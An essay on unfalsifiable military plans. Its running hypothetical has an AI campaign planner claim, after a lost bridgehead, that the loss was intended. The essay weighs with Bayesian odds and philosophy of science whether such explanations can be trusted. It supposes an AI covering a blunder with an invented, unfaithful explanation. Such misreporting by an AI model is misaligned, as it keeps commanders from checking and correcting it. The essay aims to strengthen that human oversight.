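# Unfalsifiable military plans: when every setback can be called intended

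## Plans that commanders cannot check for themselves

Philosophers of science call a claim unfalsifiable when no possible observation would count against it. A military plan is unfalsifiable in this sense when its defenders can reconcile it with anything that happens in the field. They treat ground gained as a sign that the plan is working and say that any ground lost was part of the plan. Commanders and their admirers reasoned this way long before computers. The subject has become more pressing because armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft plans, and a later system might direct a whole campaign for reasons that no officer could follow.

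In an invented case, an army puts an AI system in charge of a thirty-day campaign to capture a port. The system issues the orders, human officers carry them out, and a general keeps the authority to halt everything. On day 2 a brigade crosses a river and seizes a bridgehead, a patch of the far bank that an attacker holds so that more troops can cross. On day 5 the enemy counterattacks and takes it back. The army loses several hundred soldiers and most of its bridging equipment. The general asks what went wrong, and the system replies that nothing did. It says the brigade's job was to draw the enemy's reserves north, away from the road to the port, and that losing the bridgehead was always part of the plan. Nobody on the staff had heard this before day 5. The system's reasoning spans millions of simulated campaigns, more than anyone could read in a year, and the next orders, for a second brigade,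 are due at dawn.

The system in this story is an *opaque planner*, meaning a system or person whose plans must be carried out by people who cannot follow or check the reasons for them. The fall of the bridgehead is a *setback*, an outcome during execution that looks bad by those people's ordinary standards. The system's reply is an *intended-sacrifice explanation*, the claim, made after a setback, that the loss was a deliberate part of the plan.

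These terms are neutral. Armies do give up positions on purpose, so the system's reply on day 5 may be true, or the system may have invented it that day to cover a blunder. Whether a planner is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. A plan can be quite clear to an engineer with a month to study it and still baffle the infantry colonel who has to cross the river.

### The case for obeying anyway

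In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that refusing AI plans they cannot check could be worse for commanders than accepting them. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command. They expect advanced AI to form far better strategic judgments than humans in some domains, because it can search many more possibilities and can learn by playing against itself instead of from human precedent. They argue that the more original such a judgment is, the less a commander will understand it at first, just as Go masters mistook the AlphaGo program's move 37 for an error. Asking the system for an explanation will not solve this, they say, because it can produce a plausible account that has little to do with the computation behind its advice. They compare this to a parent telling a child that the presents under the tree came from Santa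 Claus.

The commander must then either act on advice that makes no sense or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who trusted a similar machine.

Their historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant's Union army had stalled in its attempt to take Vicksburg, a city on the Mississippi. Grant proposed to leave his supply lines behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought this reckless, because Grant would be putting himself where an enemy "would be glad to manoeuvre a year" to get him. The accepted military thinking of the time supported Sherman, but he obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

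The Vicksburg story supports less of the argument than it seems to. Sherman understood the plan. He feared that the army would be stuck deep in hostile country without supplies, and the march itself would show within weeks whether he was right. Grant's plan was highly original but can be stated in one sentence, which counts against the idea that more original plans are harder to understand. Sherman also knew Grant, and Hill and Blair themselves attribute his obedience to his trust in Grant. Finally, Vicksburg comes to mind because the plan worked, and nobody offers as a model a subordinate who set aside his doubts and marched into a disaster.

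The third step is stronger, and it is the one that matters at the bridgehead. Hill and Blair distrust after-the-fact explanations, and the claim that a loss was an intended sacrifice is one. If a staff cannot tell a faithful explanation from an invented one in peacetime, it will not be able to do so overnight with a brigade waiting. Hill and Blair propose to stop relying on explanations and instead have several independently built AI systems check each other.

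Hill and Blair also worry about delay. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and decided more slowly because they questioned the system's logic. Hill and Blair treat this as a drawback, but the leaders may just as well have been doing their job. Which reading is right depends on whether the advice was good.

The same worry came up at an earlier War College conference that Hill helped to organize. Breaking Defense's report on the conference, *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, records a participant asking when an officer should give up on understanding the machine and "hit the I-believe button". The report also raises a question about unity of command, the principle that one person commands all the forces in an operation. An officer who can approve or reject a plan but cannot understand it may not really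 be in command.

### What the outcome of a campaign can settle

A practical officer might answer that results will sort this out. Let the system run, and see whether the port falls.

In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Anthony Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the War College, contrasts plans with software that labels a shape in a photograph as an enemy tank. Someone can in principle go and look for the tank, and engineers can retrain the software if it was wrong. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan is right, and people may still dispute it after the war. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on spurious correlations. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles, such as where the enemy's reserves are, have a right answer that more data can help to find. Mysteries, such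 as what the enemy commander will do with those reserves next week, have no objectively correct solution.

Suppose the port falls on day 30. That fits the system's explanation of the bridgehead, but it also fits a blunder on day 5 that a stronger army later made up for, or an enemy that ran out of fuel for unrelated reasons. If the port holds out instead, every other plan might still have done worse. In either case, the general would have to know what would have happened under the other plans to judge this one, and the campaign can't be rerun to find out.

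This argument applies to single campaigns. Over many campaigns, results do carry information, and losing nine out of ten is evidence against a planner. Pfaff's remedy depends on this kind of repetition. He wants commanders to judge the "fit" between the whole human-machine team and its environment at every decision cycle, by asking whether its picture of the battlefield is accurate, whether its explanations are plausible in context, and whether feedback changes its behavior. Trust would then grow the way people come to trust their own senses, and he remarks that a predator needs to catch only enough of its prey to survive. But a predator gets many chases, while an army may fight only one major campaign against a given enemy and cannot reuse a destroyed brigade. The approach looks most useful for the many small decisions inside a campaign, which the general on day 5 has to examine anyway.

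Numbers collected while a plan is being carried out can also mislead. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress in the Vietnam War by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the count to please their superiors, and the total was a poor indicator of the enemy's determination to keep fighting. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure.

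Results are least useful for judging advice when the advice was vague. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire, which fulfilled the prophecy just as a victory would have.

### What AI does in military planning in late 2026

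The superhuman campaign planner at the bridgehead is hypothetical, and no public source describes a system like it. Armed forces do have software that helps staffs find targets, summarize intelligence and draft *courses of action*, the alternative outline plans a commander chooses from. The best public evidence about this software comes from the United States.

In DASH 3, a 2025 US Air Force experiment in Las Vegas with Canadian and British partners, AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute. Henley reports this in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, and adds that 97% of the best system's output was viable and tactically valid. People typically needed about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard. This compares the best machine with typical human performance, which somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. Richards and Arrington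 (2026) note in *The Machine Staff* that the vendor behind the 97% had cleaned and organized the data before the software was given the problem, and that the exercise was a two-week sprint. One operator called some of the output "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work. "Viable" here means that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is a much weaker standard than beating an enemy who fights back.

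In June 2026 the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, whose AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are to recommend courses of action under human supervision. In July the Army tested COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action, at a large exercise in California. According to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, COA-GPT remains an experimental research platform, and its program manager says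 the Army is "not replacing Soldiers with AI".

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is a bigger and less exotic program. It replaces the Army's separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data, on which everyone from a single soldier to a corps can run applications and AI tools. The Army announced in July that NGC2 was "ready to scale" (*Army leaders*, 2026), though the general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized". In October the Army awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million for one year to build applications for it (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Army Modernization* (2026) a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but found no detailed schedule of which units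 get the system when.

The documented use of AI in combat is support for targeting. Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, and had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. But choosing targets quickly is a different task from deciding which bridgehead to give up.

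*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a sales pitch written for the company Scale AI, describes the closest thing to the hypothetical planner, a planning project called Thunderforge. The vendor's design goals are for Thunderforge's agents to eventually run thousands of simulations overnight and produce "living plans" that adjust themselves as the battlefield changes.

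The official term "super intelligence" does not indicate whether commanders can check a system's plans. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* notes that the new term covers the same systems. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* shows an Air Force command already using it for a strategy about data labeling, staff training and ordinary AI tools.

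Even a planner that isn't superhuman can become opaque if the people around it stop checking its work. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of exercising judgment. Pfaff cites work by John Zerilli and colleagues on how AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop paying attention. Richards and Arrington want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, but warn against cutting too much human expertise. An officer who has never built an estimate by hand is less likely to notice a bad one.

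### Why a computer can check a proof but not a campaign

People can sometimes rely on an argument they cannot follow. In mathematics, a computer can check it for them. Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem so intricate that Scholze still had some doubts about the proof. In December 2020 he publicly asked for a computer check, a project known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A team led by Johan Commelin completed it in July 2022 using Lean, a proof checker. In Lean, every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program rejects the proof if any step does not. A reader who cannot follow the proof can still accept the theorem, provided that the formal statement matches the claim and the checker works.

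An expert at the War College conference thought an AI might well print a certificate like that for a war plan, in the form of a proof that the plan was the best possible, *assuming the information the AI received was correct*. The expert complained that the proof would be a search tree too big for any human to look through. A computer could look through the tree, so its size is a smaller problem than the assumption that the information is correct.

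Suppose the system at the bridgehead supplies such a proof on day 5. It shows that, within the system's model of the campaign, no plan takes the port with fewer losses than the one that gives up the far bank, and a checker confirms every line. The general now knows something true about the model, but not whether the enemy's reserves are where the model puts them or whether their commander will take the bait. Unlike a mathematician's axioms, which can be stipulated, a general's premises include guesses about an opponent who is trying to make them false. Probasco and colleagues also cite research that few tactical or operational models, outside those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. They point out that even weather, which obeys known physical laws and is measured everywhere, is reliably predictable only about a week ahead.

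A computer can check parts of a plan mathematically before anyone moves, such as fuel, range, timings and the load a bridge can bear. The viability scores in the Las Vegas experiment largely covered factors of this kind. Even for these parts, the intended-sacrifice explanation can make an error hard to establish. If a check on day 1 had shown that the ferries could not carry enough ammunition to hold the far bank, the staff would have reported an error in the plan, and the system could have replied that the plan never intended to hold it.

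## How calling a loss intended removes it as evidence

The fall of the bridgehead was a reason to doubt the plan until day 5, when the system told the general that the loss was intended. If the general accepts this, the loss no longer counts against the plan, even though the situation on the river is the same.

After a setback, someone offers a purpose for it that nobody had mentioned before, in this case drawing the enemy's reserves north. The benefit is expected only later. If the road to the port is supposed to be open by day 20, nobody can check that at dawn on day 6, when the second brigade has to move. If the enemy throws the second brigade back too, the same purpose can explain the new loss, because a bigger fight in the north would draw more reserves.

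Ukrainian outlets, which are hardly neutral, describe how Russian accounts of the 2022 invasion repeatedly presented setbacks as intended. According to UkraineWorld's *From "Kyiv in Three Days" to Managing Defeat*, Russian Telegram channels called the retreats from northern Ukraine and Snake Island "gestures of goodwill". Ukraine's autumn counteroffensives made goodwill hard to believe, and when Russian troops left the right bank of Kherson region, the channels spoke of "tactical regroupings" to preserve forces for later. Ukrinform's *How Kremlin propaganda adjusts its playbook amid Russian army's battlefield failures* reports that in August the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced a "deliberate slowdown" of the offensive to spare civilians. The channels and Shoigu gave different purposes, but they always presented the outcome as Russia's choice. The wording alone doesn't prove any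 of these claims false.

Some purposes are much easier to check than others. If the bridgehead was meant as a lure, enemy units should have moved toward it, and drones or intercepted radio traffic can show whether they did. If it was meant to buy time, the staff should be able to name what the army did with the time, such as bringing up artillery.

A claim that the loss avoided something worse is harder to check, because the worse thing never happened. The system's explanation might be that the enemy would have encircled any brigade that dug in on the far bank. Officers can look for a force that could have done this, but even if they find one, they can only argue about whether it would have encircled the brigade.

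The system may have good reason to keep the purpose of a loss secret from most of the staff, since a deception known to a whole headquarters may not fool the enemy for long. But it could still tell two or three officers, and if it refuses to tell anyone, nobody can check its plan.

### What the loss is worth before anyone explains it

In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey counts an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when the alternative is. He uses unicorns as an example. People have explored most of the world's land, so he puts the chance of having found no unicorns at 1% if they exist and 100% if they don't. Dividing the first number by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 1/100, so having found none is strong evidence that unicorns don't exist.

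Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, states it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

The plan is *sound* if it would take the port with losses the army can sustain, and *failing* if it would not. Before day 5, the general gives the plan a 0.70 probability of being sound, or odds of 7 to 3. The staff estimate that a sound plan would lose a bridgehead like this one with probability 0.20, and a failing plan with probability 0.60. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.60, or one third, so losing the bridgehead lowers the odds to 7 to 9 and the general's confidence to 0.44.

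The same calculation is easier to follow with a hundred campaigns. Seventy of the plans are sound, and 14 of those lose the bridgehead. Thirty are failing, and 18 of those lose it. So 14 of the 32 plans that lose the bridgehead are sound, or 44%. Of the 68 plans that hold it, 56 are sound, so if the brigade had held on, the general's confidence would have risen to 82%.

These numbers are invented, and a real staff would argue about each of them. *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a textbook chapter, credits the statistician I. J. Good with using the rule in reverse to measure how strongly a person already believes something. The general can apply this method to the 0.70. If one loss of this kind would leave the general undecided, the starting odds must have been 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

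The effect of a loss depends heavily on how confident the general was beforehand. A general who began at 0.95 would drop only to 0.86 after the same loss. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, stresses that such resistance to bad news can be entirely rational, since a well-supported belief ought to survive one bad result. Two officers can therefore disagree about the plan after day 5 without either reasoning badly.

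### A plan that fits every outcome

Losing the bridgehead can count against the plan even if, as the system's defenders may argue, a sound plan could easily have lost it. The staff's estimate already allows for that by giving sound plans a 0.20 chance of the loss. The same reasoning applies to coin tosses. Sober (2007) points out in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* that the hypothesis of a fair coin is logically consistent with every possible sequence of heads and tails. Tosses can still be evidence about the coin, because some sequences are much less probable if it is fair than if it is biased.

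The loss is no evidence about the plan only if it is equally probable under a sound plan and a failing one. Suppose the plan's defenders accept this and put both probabilities at 0.60. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and confidence in the plan stays at 0.70. But the chance of keeping the bridgehead is now 0.40 under either kind of plan, so keeping it would also have left confidence at 0.70. Defenders who give the loss no weight as evidence therefore can't count keeping the bridgehead as support for the plan.

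Some will go further and say that the loss shows the plan is *working*. The rule that applies here is called conservation of expected evidence, a name coined by Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The average of the possible posterior probabilities, each weighted by the chance of ending up there, must equal the prior. For the general, with S for a sound plan and L for the loss:

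P(S) = P(S|L) × P(L) + P(S|not L) × P(not L)

0.70 = 0.44 × 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.68 (allowing for rounding)

If one outcome would raise confidence, the other must lower it. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must also balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. The general had a 32% chance of losing 26 points of confidence and a 68% chance of gaining 12, and these cancel out.

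Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. An evil life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were said to try to appear virtuous. Fear in prison was also taken as proof, as was calm. Someone watching a single trial would hear only one argument from each pair and might find it reasonable, but Spee had seen enough trials to hear both.

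A headquarters hears an explanation only for what actually happened, like someone watching a single trial. But the general can work out what the opposite outcome would have meant. On day 4 the brigade still held the far bank. If the system counted losing the bank as a sign of success, then still holding it was a bad sign, and the system had a reason to report a problem that day, but it reported nothing.

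### What the explanation is worth

Real sacrifices exist, so the general should not ignore the explanation either. Suppose that one sound plan in ten includes this particular sacrifice, and that such a plan loses the bridgehead with probability 0.95. The other nine lose it with probability 0.20, as before. The chance of the loss under a sound plan is then

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.275

and the general's confidence falls to 0.52 instead of 0.44.

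The defenders would like to use the 0.95, since they say the plan made the loss almost certain. Costa explains that they can't pick the best-fitting version of a theory after the fact. They have to average the probabilities that all its versions gave to the evidence, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand. Gershman describes this kind of rescue as a hypothesis with a low prior probability and a high likelihood, here 0.10 and 0.95. For the explanation to cancel the loss as evidence completely, about 53% of sound plans would have to include the sacrifice.

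Even if the plan has a 52% chance of being sound, the system's claim that the loss on day 5 was intended is probably false. When the bridgehead falls, there is an 18% chance that the plan is sound and the loss was intended, a 34% chance that the plan is sound and the loss was bad luck, and a 48% chance that the plan is failing. A general who trusts the plan should still consider bad luck about twice as likely as an intended loss.

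A staff officer who says that no competent planner would throw away a brigade's bridging equipment is arguing like Stephen Jay Gould, who said that no competent designer would have given the panda its clumsy thumb. Creationists replied to Gould that nobody knows what the designer wanted. Sober thinks this is a good reply, but it also prevents creationists from using pandas as evidence for design, because if nobody knows the designer's goals, nobody can say what a designed panda would look like. The same applies when the system answers the officer by calling the loss intended. If nobody can say what the plan should look like, the loss can't count against it, but it can't support it either.

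Sober's rule is that assumptions about goals need support independent of the observation they are meant to explain. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that this is too strict, because it would forbid plainly valid everyday reasoning, such as working out people's purposes from what they do. The general is also in a better position than Sober's biologists, because everybody knows that the planner's final goal is the port.

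The calculation above partly satisfies both sides. It lets the staff infer a purpose from the loss, since the share of sound plans that include the sacrifice rises from 10% before day 5 to 35% after it. But the 10% has to come from evidence other than the loss, such as earlier campaigns or exercises. If the staff raise it to 50% because the bridgehead fell, they are counting the same loss twice.

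So far the general has only allowed for the possibility that the loss was a sacrifice, which any captain on the staff could have pointed out. The system's claim that it was one counts in its favor only if a system that meant to lose the bridgehead is more likely to say so than one that blundered. Hill and Blair's warning about comforting explanations applies here. If every system gives this explanation after every loss, hearing it changes nothing and confidence stays at 0.52. Suppose instead that sound planners admit bad luck, while failing ones always claim a sacrifice. The explanation then rules out bad luck, and confidence drops to 0.27, well below where it would be if nobody had considered sacrifices.

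The result is very different if the plan predicted the loss. Suppose that on day 1 the system gave a 95% chance of losing the bridgehead by day 5. Assume that this forecast left the general's confidence in the plan at 0.70, and that a failing plan would still lose the bridgehead with probability 0.60. When the bridgehead falls, the general's confidence *rises* to 0.79. The system took a real risk by making the forecast, because confidence would have fallen to 0.23 if the brigade had held.

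| What the general assumes | Chance of loss if sound | Chance of loss if failing | Confidence after a loss | Confidence if the bridgehead holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sacrifice considered | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| One sound plan in ten includes it | 0.275 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Loss as likely either way | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Loss named in advance | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

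It may seem odd that the same event with the same purpose is worth 0.52 in one case and 0.79 in the other. Philosophers have long argued about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than explaining it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other support, and that this support is what makes it more credible.

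Keynes seems to be right about the bridgehead. If the plan includes the sacrifice, the loss is 95% likely whether the general hears of the sacrifice on day 1 or day 5. The forecast matters because it raises the general's belief that this plan includes the sacrifice from one in ten to near certainty. A sealed copy of the plan, opened on day 5, would do the same, as long as the system had not sealed ten different plans. Advance commitments, meaning dated statements that nobody can alter later, are useful because they establish what was in the plan.

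A run of correct forecasts can also show that the planner is good at its job. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the encyclopedia, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 flips in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction about the last flip, because a reliable method is a far more believable explanation than 99 lucky guesses. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes imagines a psychic whose long and precise predictions about a stranger's life all come true, which would give the stranger some reason to believe in her powers. Neither case requires anyone to understand the method, so an opaque planner could earn trust the same way.

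Correctly forecasting one lost bridgehead is much weaker evidence than correctly forecasting 99 coin flips. Failing plans lose the bridgehead 60% of the time anyway, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. If the far bank was so exposed that any plan would have lost it, the loss was easy to forecast, and the forecast should add almost nothing to our confidence in the system.

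### When the losses keep coming

Suppose the second brigade crosses on day 6 and the enemy destroys its bridgehead too. If the general doesn't consider that either loss might be an intended sacrifice, and the losses are independent given the quality of the plan, each loss multiplies the odds that the plan is good by one third. The general's confidence in the plan falls from 0.70 to 0.44 after the first loss and to 0.21 after the second. If both crossings failed because of the same broken ferries, the second loss should lower that confidence by less.

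The system can supply a new purpose for each loss. Gershman notes that conspiracy theories tend to need such additions, with each shaky assumption supported by another. People who call the Holocaust a hoax must explain where six million Jews went, then why immigration statistics contradict that explanation, and then who supposedly falsified the statistics. If each new purpose has a one in ten chance of being part of a sound plan, independently of the others, three losses reduce confidence to 0.18. Confidence still falls, though more slowly than it would without the explanations.

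The defenders have a better reply: a planner who sacrifices once is more likely to do it again. This is reasonable, and it changes the results considerably. Suppose one sound plan in ten belongs to a sacrificing planner, who loses each bridgehead with probability 0.95. The general's confidence in the plan is then 0.52 after one loss, 0.45 after two, 0.50 after three and 0.60 after four, so every loss from the third on raises it.

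The arithmetic is correct, but the strange result depends on assuming that every failing plan holds about 40% of its bridgeheads, which makes a perfect record of defeat start to look deliberate. Some failing plans are much worse than that. Suppose a third of them lose 95% of their bridgeheads and the rest lose fewer, so that the average loss rate is still 60%. Four straight losses then leave confidence at 0.40 instead of 0.60. A long string of defeats is about equally likely under a brilliant plan of sacrifice and a hopeless plan, so further defeats hardly help to tell them apart. The general would need a different kind of evidence, such as whether the road to the port is getting emptier.

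People seem to discount bad results when something hidden might be causing them. Gershman describes an experiment in which volunteers played prospectors choosing between two mines. In one condition a bandit sometimes swapped a mine's contents for rocks, and in another a tycoon sometimes swapped them for gold, but the volunteers never knew when. They learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition, where the rocks could only have come from the mine itself. This was sensible because the experimenters had told them the truth about the bandit, whereas a staff told by the planner that losses were deliberate sacrifices has only the planner's word for it.

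### Untestable or only untested

Nobody has confirmed the system's explanation at dawn on day 6, but that doesn't make it untestable. The philosopher Elie Zahar distinguished these two faults, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. An explanation meant to rescue a theory may have no new observable consequences, or it may have some that nobody has yet verified. "The loss served the plan" has none, while "The loss drew the enemy's reserves north" has at least one, that the reserves go north.

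According to *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism* (2013), Adolf Grünbaum held that an ad hoc hypothesis may later stop being ad hoc if its theory makes the right kind of progress in the meantime.

For the general, this could happen within days. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the reserves go north by day 9 if the bridgehead was a lure, and a 20% chance if it was not. If reconnaissance finds them moving north, the chance that it was a lure rises from 18% to 47%, and confidence in the plan rises from 52% to 69%. If they stay where they are, the chance that it was a lure drops to 5%, and confidence in the plan falls to 44%, about where it was before anyone mentioned a lure.

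The date matters as much as the observation. A purpose that can be confirmed only when the port falls is testable, but not in time to help the second brigade. If the reserves have not moved by day 9 and the system now gives day 15 instead, the general has a new claim to test and a reason to expect another new date when day 15 comes. The general can limit this by asking on day 5 which enemy units should move, where to and by when. If the system names a division and a date, one reconnaissance flight may be enough to check the claim.

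## Protected theories in science, and how a plan differs from a theory

The general's request for a named division and a date requires the system to make a claim that could turn out to be wrong. Philosophers of science have argued about demands like this for more than a century, because scientists also protect their theories from contrary evidence, and some of those theories were worth protecting.

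### Theories that fit every case

In *Science*, the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1962) recalls telling the Viennese psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

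Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could say that the murderer suffered from repression and that the rescuer had achieved sublimation, the redirection of base drives toward something admirable. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behavior that either theory would fail to explain. Their admirers thought this was the best argument for the theories, but he came to see it as their weakness.

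A sound theory can explain opposite outcomes. Physics explains both why a stone sinks and why a cork floats, and a physicist who has weighed and measured them can predict which will sink. But as Popper describes Freud's and Adler's theories, nobody could have used either to predict which man was a danger to the child. Similarly, a competent planner prepares both for the bridgehead to hold and for it to fall, so a plan that has a use for either outcome is not suspicious in itself. The general objects that nobody heard about a use for losing the bridgehead until it had fallen.

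Popper contrasted these theories with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Hardly anyone else expected this, and photographs showing the stars in their usual places would have counted heavily against Einstein's theory. "The more a theory forbids, the better it is," Popper concluded. He also wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. If planners promise only that the port will fall in the end, nothing that happens on day 6 can contradict their plan.

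Popper thought irrefutable ideas could have value. He had no doubt that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, and he believed that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths. A staff officer who shows that nothing could refute the system's explanation has not shown that it is false.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Popper's rule works best when a failed prediction clearly refutes one particular idea. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued, early in the twentieth century, that in physics it often doesn't. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic. Newton's laws alone do not say where any planet will be tonight. To work that out, astronomers also need auxiliary hypotheses, background assumptions about such things as the masses of the planets and how many there are. If T is the main theory, A the auxiliary hypotheses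 and O the predicted observation, then:

If T and A are true, O will happen.

O did not happen.

Therefore T and A are not both true.

The failure shows that something is wrong, but not what. The general's reasoning on day 5 had the same form. If the plan was sound, the ferries worked, the intelligence was accurate and the plan needed the far bank, then the brigade should still have been holding that bank. An ordinary excuse would be that the ferries failed or the intelligence was wrong. Calling the loss an intended sacrifice instead means rejecting the assumption that the plan needed the far bank, an assumption nobody on the staff had thought to write down.

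The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example of someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none. This person could give up the belief, decide that this is some other street, or conclude that the scene is a hallucination. Quine argued that logic alone does not rule out any of these responses, though he did not think all of them were reasonable. People can therefore keep any belief if they are willing to change enough of their others.

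Some claims are much harder to protect from refutation than others. Gillies thinks astronomers could refute Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses by observing enough positions that don't lie on an ellipse, which is a fairly direct test. The forecast that the enemy's reserves will go north by day 9 is similarly hard to protect, because if a defender blames the drone's camera, the staff can send another drone.

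Duhem argued that scientists must rely on good sense to decide when to stop defending a failing theory. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot had spent years adding assumptions to save the theory that light consists of particles, and Duhem praised him for giving it up once an experiment showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. But Duhem's own good sense was not always reliable. He had warned that even Newton's law of gravity was provisional, yet in a wartime booklet of 1915, as Gillies recounts, he dismissed Einstein's relativity as a product of the German mind's poor judgment. Good sense is even less help in judging an opaque planner, because its defenders will say that it plans better than officers who rely on good sense.

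### Rescues that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to shield their theories. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he imagines an astronomer who finds a planet straying from the path Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. A new telescope, which takes three years to build, finds nothing, so the astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the unseen planet. A satellite finds no dust, so the astronomer suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. A second satellite finds no magnetic field, but nobody abandons Newton's theory.

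Each of these excuses was testable, so testability alone cannot separate good rescues from bad ones. Lakatos instead judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research program. Its scientists keep a *hard core* of central claims and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a program is progressive if each change leads to new and unexpected predictions, at least some of which turn out to be true. Otherwise it is degenerating. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos gave Marxism as an example of a degenerating program. Marxists had explained why the first socialist revolution came in backward Russia and why workers in Budapest later rose against a socialist state, but he said these explanations were all "cooked up after the event".

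### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers tried the same kind of rescue twice in the nineteenth century, and it worked once. Uranus had been straying from its calculated path for decades, and by the 1840s the error was larger than ever. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes the explanations astronomers tried. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, blamed inaccurate old observations, until new ones disagreed with his tables too. Others proposed a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed the planet down, or a massive moon, but none of these fitted the data. The remaining explanations were that gravity worked differently so far from the sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

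The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier was sure that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. On June 1, 1846, he told the Academy of Sciences in Paris where it should be, to within about 10 degrees. In August he refined the position and added that the planet should appear as a disc through a telescope. On September 23, Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory received a letter from Le Verrier asking him to look for it. That night Galle and a younger assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, found a starlike object that was missing from their new chart, about one degree from the predicted position. By the next night it had moved, as a planet should.

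*That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) calls the discovery of Neptune a lucky find in hindsight. Still, if Le Verrier had guessed at random along the planets' path around the sky, he would have come within one degree of Neptune only about once in 180 tries.

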